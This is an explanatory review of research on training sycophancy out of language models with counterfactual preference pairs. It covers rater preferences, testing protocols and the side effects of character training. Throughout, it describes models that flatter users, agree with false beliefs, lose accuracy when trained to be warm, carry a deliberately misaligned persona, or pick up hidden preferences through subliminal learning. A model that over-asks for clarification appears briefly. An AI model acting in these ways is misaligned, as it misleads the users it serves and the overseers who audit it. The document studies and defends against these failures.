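In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) let people talk to an assistant steered to different strengths of relationship-seeking, a trait that includes warmth, humour, simulated emotion and attempts to build a bond with the user. They trained a steering vector on synthetic pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies, then applied it to an open model at five strengths (λ from −1 to 1).

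In a first check of the steering with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while the text stayed about equally coherent. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable than the avoiding ones, but liking peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and was lower at 1.

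A peak like this can make a simple test misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's average liking is 0 for a plain reply, 0.4 for a mildly flattering one and 0.1 for a very flattering one. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives:

| Comparison | Share preferring the more flattering reply |
|---|---|
| Mild against plain | 60% |
| Strong against mild | 43% |
| Strong against plain | 52% |

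People in this case would like some flattery, and labels that always favoured more of it, or always less, would not fit all three comparisons. A developer who tested only the strong version against the plain one would miss this and conclude that people don't care about flattery. The even split that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for sycophancy could hide a similar preference, though they tested only one strength.

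The starting point also matters, because ordinary assistants already flatter. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Average satisfaction was 4.41 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.76 for the accuracy-first one. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the ordinary one, although with about 50 people per version the study could have missed moderate differences.

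The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. On one benchmark, where 50% would be neutral, it agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time. So adding flattery would raise approval only a little, while removing some could lower it a good deal. The experiment can't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the accuracy-first version expressed it, because the instructions changed both.

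People may also like one part of a trait and dislike another. Rehani and colleagues found that readers trusted a chatbot more when it seemed excited to talk (a correlation of about 0.25) and less when it seemed eager to please (about −0.3). Uncritical agreement made almost no difference. An instruction to "flatter more" could change all three, and their effects on people's votes would partly cancel.

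### When the synthetic version is a caricature

Bharadwaj and colleagues' jargon pairs suggest that synthetic contrasts can be too strong. People chose the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of these pairs, compared with 54.4% in ordinary training data. This may be partly because natural replies with jargon are also more thorough. But the rewriting instructions asked for advanced terminology in one version and everyday language for non-experts in the other, so the pairs contrast two extremes. In one example, a statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

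Such a pair, like RLCD's more extreme replies, may teach a preference model little about the milder jargon that the policy uses. To avoid this, a developer can score natural and steered replies on the same scale. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score replies from 100 models for relationship-seeking and compared them with their steered versions. The median model released in 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, so a λ of 1 was well beyond typical behaviour. A developer could do the same for flattery and discard pairs in which either version falls outside the range of the policy's ordinary replies. Language models can exaggerate differences, so people should check at least a sample of the scores.

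### What human datasets already reward

Developers can also look for traits in existing human votes before making any pairs. *Feedback Forensics*, a tool from Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), has a language model decide which of two replies shows more of a trait, then compares its answers with people's choices. The result is a number between −1 and 1:

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × share of pairs that differ in the trait

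Suppose 300 pairs out of 1,000 differ in flattery, and people choose the more flattering reply in 180 of them. Agreement is 0.6, so strength is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. If only 10 pairs differed and people chose the more flattering reply in all of them, strength would be 0.01. Agreement is therefore more informative than strength for a rare trait.

In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, people favoured structured formatting (strength 0.17), longer replies (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). In another dataset, where different kinds of annotator labelled the same pairs, the preference for longer replies was 0.30–0.32 for experts, 0.37 for other people and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for structured formatting followed the same order. Model judges seem to favour the same features as people, but more strongly, perhaps because they rely on simpler rules.

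In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derive features from pairs of replies rather than starting from a list of traits. They represent each reply's meaning as a list of numbers, subtract one reply's list from the other's, and train a small network to describe each difference using about 4 of 32 possible features. A language model names the features from examples, and a regression then estimates how each feature changes a reply's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

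Votes can measure people's preference for a trait only if the dataset's replies differ on that trait. The way developers generate replies therefore limits what votes can measure. In one dataset, replies sampled from 21 models differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In another, a single model instructed to write replies with diverse values produced replies that differed more in content.

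Movva and colleagues found that people's preferences often reversed between datasets. Reddit users favoured replies that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while annotators of the Community Alignment dataset voted against them. In Community Alignment, optimistic replies that left out criticism were 12 points more likely to win. A counterfactual pair about the café would match one group's preferences and contradict the other's.

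Some of the patterns have misleading names. For example, Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured replies that mentioned sustainability, by 34 points, apparently because the subject was irrelevant to the questions. Researchers can use counterfactual pairs to check such correlations, and the natural data to check whether a pair resembles anything people see.

Movva and colleagues also used their features to correct labels. People on Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, often when the other reply contained something unsafe. After the researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs, a preference model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores held steady. For traits common enough in natural data, relabelling avoids caricatures because no one has to write a new reply, but it overrules the people who voted.

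### Whether raters' choices are the right target

Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) raised doubts about raters' choices in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic preference dataset in terms of 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, although people also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

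They then wrote prompts that stated 266 misconceptions. For each prompt, they paired a persuasive sycophantic reply that agreed with the user with a truthful reply that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong. Five people judged each pair without looking anything up. They usually chose the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the preference model used for Claude 2 chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. When the truthful reply corrected the user without explaining why, the model chose the sycophantic one 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

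The people in that experiment, like the raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, were judging replies to someone else. People who talk to an assistant themselves seem to like sycophancy more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say their assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

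Some votes may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot when asked about values. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Preferences can also change with experience. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially rated relationship-seeking assistants 11 points more engaging than colder versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. People who talked to the relationship-seeking assistants felt sadder when the conversations ended, yet after a month their emotional and social health was no better than that of people given the colder versions. Most preference datasets contain ratings from a single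 conversation, which would have overstated how much people liked the warmer assistants in the long run.

"Agreement with people" can thus mean at least two things, and some developers aim for neither:

| Standard | Question about the café replies | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' choice | Which reply do people pick on first reading? | Votes on pairs |
| Considered judgement | Which would they pick after checking the figures, or after running the café for a year? | Votes after extra information or time |
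| Written principle | Which reply follows the developer's rule against empty praise? | Comparison with the text of the rule |

Miscalibration for sycophancy rose after training, which is a failure by the first standard. The change could be a success under a rule against flattery, because the preference models chose the sycophantic version less often. People's considered judgement is the hardest of the three standards to measure, and the even split among raters doesn't reveal what that judgement would be. A developer who relies on a principle should say so instead of presenting the labels as human preferences. A principle also doesn't prevent pairs whose difference nobody notices, or pairs that teach the model about a caricature.

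### A protocol for testing pairs

Before training, a developer could test a batch of pairs as follows:

1. Write down which of the three standards the labels should meet, and what result would count against them.
2. Draw pairs at random from those that survived filtering. Include at least three strengths of the trait and several kinds of situation.
3. Ask one group of people which reply shows more of the trait, whether the facts or advice differ, and whether each reply sounds like something an assistant would write.
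4. Ask a different group which reply is better, in random order and with ties allowed. Asking them about the trait first could influence their choice.
5. Have some people bring their own questions, so that the replies flatter them instead of a stranger.
6. Show some raters the relevant facts and ask again, or return to them after a few weeks.
7. Run the preference model on the same pairs, before and after training.

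The number of pairs determines how precise the answer is. If a share *p* of *n* pairs goes one way, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

When preferences are split almost evenly, 100 pairs give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 400 give about 5. If people truly prefer the frank reply in 60% of pairs, a test needs about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. These numbers apply to each strength and situation separately, so 400 pairs spread evenly over four situations give a margin of about 10 points for each situation.

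Bharadwaj and colleagues paid a dollar per judgement. At that rate, 400 pairs with three judges each would cost $1,200 before fees. The best way to spend the money when estimating the overall share of people who prefer the frank reply is to have one judge on each of many pairs. Checking a preference model's scores on individual pairs takes several judges per pair, and even then most of the judges can disagree with most people. If 60% of all people would prefer the frank reply in a given pair, most of three randomly chosen judges will prefer it only 65% of the time, and most of nine judges 73% of the time.

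On pairs like that, a model that always sided with the larger group would disagree with a panel of three 35% of the time, and two separate panels would disagree with each other 46% of the time. The developer can get a fair benchmark by having a second panel judge some of the pairs. A miscalibration of 40% is poor if the panels agree on nearly everything, but respectable if they disagree almost half the time.

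Testing a preference model on the same pairs before and after training also makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs it judges differently after training affect the result. Suppose that, out of 400 pairs, training corrects 30 wrong answers and makes 14 right ones wrong. The error rate falls by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3. Treating the two results as separate samples would give a margin of about 7, too wide to rule out chance as the cause of the improvement.

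The answers about perception and realism help the developer decide what to do when people vote against the label. If people couldn't tell which reply flattered more, the rewriting instruction needs to be stronger. If they thought the flattering reply sounded absurd, the instruction needs to be weaker. If both replies seemed natural and the difference was obvious, but people still preferred the flattery, they disagree with the developer about flattery, and rewriting the pair won't change that.

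## What the trained assistant picks up besides the trait

After training on the pairs, an assistant may be franker about the cold-soup café, but it may also be ruder, be less accurate or overuse a stock phrase. Most of the evidence on such side effects comes from policies trained directly on example replies rather than on scores. Researchers trained some of these policies with DPO and others with plain fine-tuning, which teaches the policy to imitate good replies without using rejected ones.

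### Why the training route matters

In DPO, the policy trains on the text of both the chosen and the rejected reply, so it can pick up anything that distinguishes the chosen one, including facts, phrasing and punctuation.

Suppose every frank reply about the café contains "let's look at the numbers". DPO can make that phrase common even if the policy hardly ever used it before. A separate preference model may also learn to reward the phrase, but the policy then trains only on the scores of its own replies, so reinforcement learning can strengthen the phrase only when the policy writes it.

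A preference model brings a different risk, because the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the pairs. For example, an RLCD policy learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". A side effect found with DPO may therefore be absent with a preference model, and vice versa.

### Open Character Training

Maiya and colleagues trained three student models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with DPO and then plain fine-tuning. For DPO, GLM 4.5 Air, a stronger model, wrote the chosen replies and the students wrote the rejected ones. After DPO, each student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these texts.

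To find out which traits had changed, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, without revealing its choice. A judge then inferred the choice from the reply. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to give each trait an Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess. Training for a loving character also made the models less likely to choose traits like arrogance. The three models' rankings of the traits became much more alike, and their average correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Some of this agreement may come from GLM's own tendencies, since all three models learned from its replies.

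The fine-tuning stage made the characters more stable. In one test, the original model began answering a question in its usual voice, the trained model continued the answer, and a classifier guessed which persona had written the continuation. For Llama, the classifier scored 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after DPO and fine-tuning, where 1 is perfect. A judge also found the fully trained models more coherent than activation-steered ones in 78–94% of comparisons.

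Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, except in the deliberately misaligned persona. Their results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, are less reassuring:

| Model | Before training | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 42.9% | 45.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 35.6% |
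| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 44.5% | 46.6% | 35.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of just over 1 point, so Qwen's fall of about 7 points under two well-meaning characters is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen also gained about 10 points on a different test, WinoGrande, and an average over all the tests would have hidden both changes. The misaligned persona's low scores may be partly intended, because its character description includes giving misleading advice.

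*Side Effects of Character Training*, a later anonymous manuscript, tests each released Qwen model for the other models' characters as well as its own. It uses the method from *EigenBench* (2025), in which models respond to dilemmas and judge one another's responses against a written description of a character. Training for a character raised a model's Elo score for that character by 156 points on average, making the underlying score about 2.5 times as high. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for goodness.

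The side effects were sometimes as large as the intended ones. Training for sarcasm raised the misalignment score by 140 points, more than training for misalignment did (115). Training for any character other than goodness, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score. The loving model's goodness score had already fallen at the DPO stage, so the later fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

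Telling the untrained model to be sarcastic didn't make it seem misaligned, apparently because the judges recognised the sarcasm as a performance. A developer therefore can't rely on prompting to predict the effects of training. The results cover only one small model, though, and the judges included the trained models themselves. The manuscript acknowledges that a misaligned model may be a poor judge of misalignment.

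### Good examples instead of pairs

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a Google DeepMind team describes training Gemini 3 Flash to have a set of positive traits. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote replies with the relevant trait in its instructions, then refined the replies in a separate conversation. The team removed the instructions before training Flash on the replies. In some experiments, it also trained Flash on documents describing a Gemini with these traits.

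The team compared plain fine-tuning on the good replies with a form of DPO. For DPO, it generated a rejected reply to each prompt without the trait instruction, and a critique stage checked that this reply didn't show the trait strongly anyway. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected replies extremely unlikely instead of making the good ones more likely. The loss permits this because it depends only on a difference:

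gap = β × (change in log-probability of chosen reply − change in log-probability of rejected reply)

Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the chosen reply half as likely and the rejected one a million times less likely. The gap is then 0.1 × (−0.69 + 13.82), or 1.31, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24 even though the policy has become less likely to give the chosen reply.

The team switched to bounded DPO, a variant meant to prevent this. It sometimes did slightly better than fine-tuning, but not consistently, and its settings were harder to get right, so the team concluded that it wasn't worth using. That conclusion applies to training a policy directly. A preference model doesn't assign probabilities to replies, so it can't fail in quite the way bounded DPO was meant to prevent.

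The team fine-tuned the model on examples in which it asked for clarification after vague questions, to teach it when to ask. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but the dataset had too few cases in which the right response was to answer directly. Preference pairs can have the same fault, for example if the chosen reply is always the more critical one.

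The team built a three-step check for such patterns:

1. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring structures, phrases and behaviours.
2. The team merges the lists and keeps the patterns that turned up in more than one.
3. A language model counts each remaining pattern in a larger sample.

Two kinds of opening each appeared in more than 20% of the data. One validated the user's emotions, and the other immediately agreed with or rejected the user's premise. The team removed the examples with each kind in turn and retrained the model. Openings that validated emotions fell from 26% to 20% of the model's replies, and openings that judged the premise fell from 52% to 41%.

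Removing the emotional openings made no clear difference to how willing the model was to confirm a user's delusions, though the team had suspected they were making it more willing. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped with other side effects. For example, the synthetic data included no use of software tools, and training without ordinary chat data sometimes made the model worse at using them.

### When warmer replies become less accurate

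Changing only the tone of the training replies can also change other behavior in the trained assistant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations to sound warmer. They told it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and compared 50 rewrites with the originals. They then trained five models on the warmer replies by plain fine-tuning, without pairs or a preference model.

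The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on factual and medical questions, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Yet the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, and refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests could have missed the extra errors.

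Fine-tuning itself might have caused the extra errors, so the researchers also trained three of the models on versions of the same replies rewritten to sound cold. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three smaller models on the original replies, without changing their tone. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65%, the same drop as after training on warm rewrites. They blame the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions.

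Both explanations may be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold test only on larger models and used about a tenth as many conversations as Shi and colleagues, who studied only small models. With data better matched to the tests, the small models trained on warm replies mostly kept their factual accuracy. But they scored lower on a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27 with uniformly warm replies, and only to 0.42 when the tone suited each task. Warmth itself seems to do some harm, and using it indiscriminately seems to do more.

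The results on refusals also conflict. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that fine-tuning for warmth made models easier to talk into producing harmful output. They rewrote the training conversations so that disagreeable users received warm, calming replies, which made the models less vulnerable. A developer who wants warm replies could therefore include conversations in which the assistant is kind but doesn't give in.

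All of these models learned from the replies themselves. The only evidence here from training on scores is a preliminary run by Shi and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. Training an assistant with a preference model that favours warmth could plausibly have similar effects, but one run on one model is weak evidence.

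### Preferences that the data never mention

Reading the training data can't reveal every side effect, because a preference can pass from one model to another through unrelated text, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) showed that labels alone can carry a preference. A neutral model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge, which was a copy of the same model instructed to love cats, scored how much that instruction raised the probability of each sequence. The sequence with the largest increase became the chosen reply, and the one with the smallest became the rejected reply.

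After DPO on these pairs, the neutral model's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. With every label swapped, it was 7.9 points lower. Plain fine-tuning on the chosen sequences raised it by only 0.9 points. The effect also varied between animals and was weakest for pandas.

This judge picked sequences only by how well they matched its bias, so an ordinary judge would probably pass on much less. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a setup closer to training with a preference model. A small model wrote invented words or numbers, a judge with a favourite animal scored them, and the model was trained by reinforcement learning on the full scores. The model picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 48 settings.

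The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the animals the model named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They did find that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers could influence the model's answers. Their judge's score was the probability it gave to the text, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a preference model trained on pairs would pass on such a bias.

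Selecting existing pairs can have the same effect as biased labels. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues to pick 25,000 pairs from a preference dataset of 740,000. The selected pairs seem unrelated to sycophancy, but training on them with DPO made several models more sycophantic than training on a random selection. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of selection to test for a liking for owls, without changing any pair's label. A developer who filters counterfactual pairs by a model's scores could, in principle, accidentally select for an unwanted trait.

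The first of these papers also describes how to look for hidden traits by searching for a written instruction that would make the untrained model fit the pairs better. If the best instruction for a set of café pairs were "Always agree with the user", the developer would have a specific problem to investigate.

### Training on the previous model's replies

Side effects could build up if developers use each model to write training data for the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness and a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". They then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. A language model scored the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted the trait as growing if its score rose by at least 15 points by the fourth generation or later.

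| Training method | Starting point for each generation | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chat replies | The initial model | Usually faded or held steady |
| Fine-tuning on documents | The initial model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | The previous generation | Often grew |
| DPO | The initial model | Mostly did not grow |

The trait's growth under fine-tuning on chat replies was also hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated such cases from the same first-generation model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, but it grew in only 1 of 170 when they retrained the first generation too. These models often became incoherent as the trait grew, and some "lucky" ones ended up writing mostly emojis.

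In the main DPO experiment, the chosen replies came from the latest generation and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newer model. The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model, with 100 pairs in the first round and 40 to 160 in each later round. The "lucky" trait and a mystical, effusive tone grew the most, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. The researchers didn't test sycophancy with DPO. The text usually stayed fairly coherent, which would make the change easier to miss, although sentences became much shorter in some runs.

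The effect of repeated DPO training depends on which policy each round starts from. As a hypothetical example, suppose flattery appears in 5% of the initial policy's replies and each round raises the log-odds of flattery by 1. After four rounds, the rate is about 74% if each round continues from the last, but still about 13% if every round starts from the initial policy.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer trains flattery out. If the developer keeps making new café pairs from the latest policy and always marks the franker reply as chosen, the assistant could become harsh. Restarting from the initial model would probably limit this. Roe and colleagues didn't use a separate preference model. A fixed preference model would at least keep the same standard, but one that developers retrain each round on the newest replies might drift in a similar way.

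### Checking the policy before and after training

These results suggest several tests to run on the policy itself, whichever route the developer used:

| What to test | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Traits nobody meant to change | Score replies to ordinary questions for rudeness, sarcasm, deference and honesty |
| Accuracy | Ask factual questions plainly, then add a sad remark or a false belief |
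| Refusals | Make harmful requests, including repeated attempts to talk the assistant round |
| Restraint | Ask questions that leave no room for the trait, such as "What is 1+1?" |
| Phrasing | Read random replies and count repeated openings, phrases and structures |

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt that could help a developer choose which traits to test. With this prompt, a language model reads a whole dataset and predicts how training on it would change behaviour, even on unrelated questions. The developer can write down the predictions before training and test them afterwards.

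Detecting a stock phrase that the assistant picked up in training takes a reasonably large sample of replies. If the phrase appears in 5% of replies, someone who reads 50 has a 72% chance of seeing it at least twice, and someone who reads 200 is almost certain to. Replies from before training are also needed for comparison, since the policy may have used the phrase all along.

Scores for traits vary a lot between replies, even when the policy hasn't changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the models' randomness accounted for 73–96% of the variability in before-and-after comparisons, and the scorer for at most 16%. Collecting more replies is therefore usually better than rescoring the same ones. New questions are more useful than paraphrases, because answers to paraphrases tend to be similar.

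Comparing the trained policy with the original can show that something changed, but not that the trait pairs caused it. To test the cause, the developer needs a second policy with the same amount of training on the same source conversations, but without the contrast in the trait. With DPO, the control pairs could be two neutral rewrites of each reply with random labels. With a preference model, the developer trains a second preference model on those control pairs and the same human data, then uses it in the same reinforcement learning. If both policies lose 7 points on TruthfulQA, removing the flattery pairs is unlikely to restore the lost accuracy.
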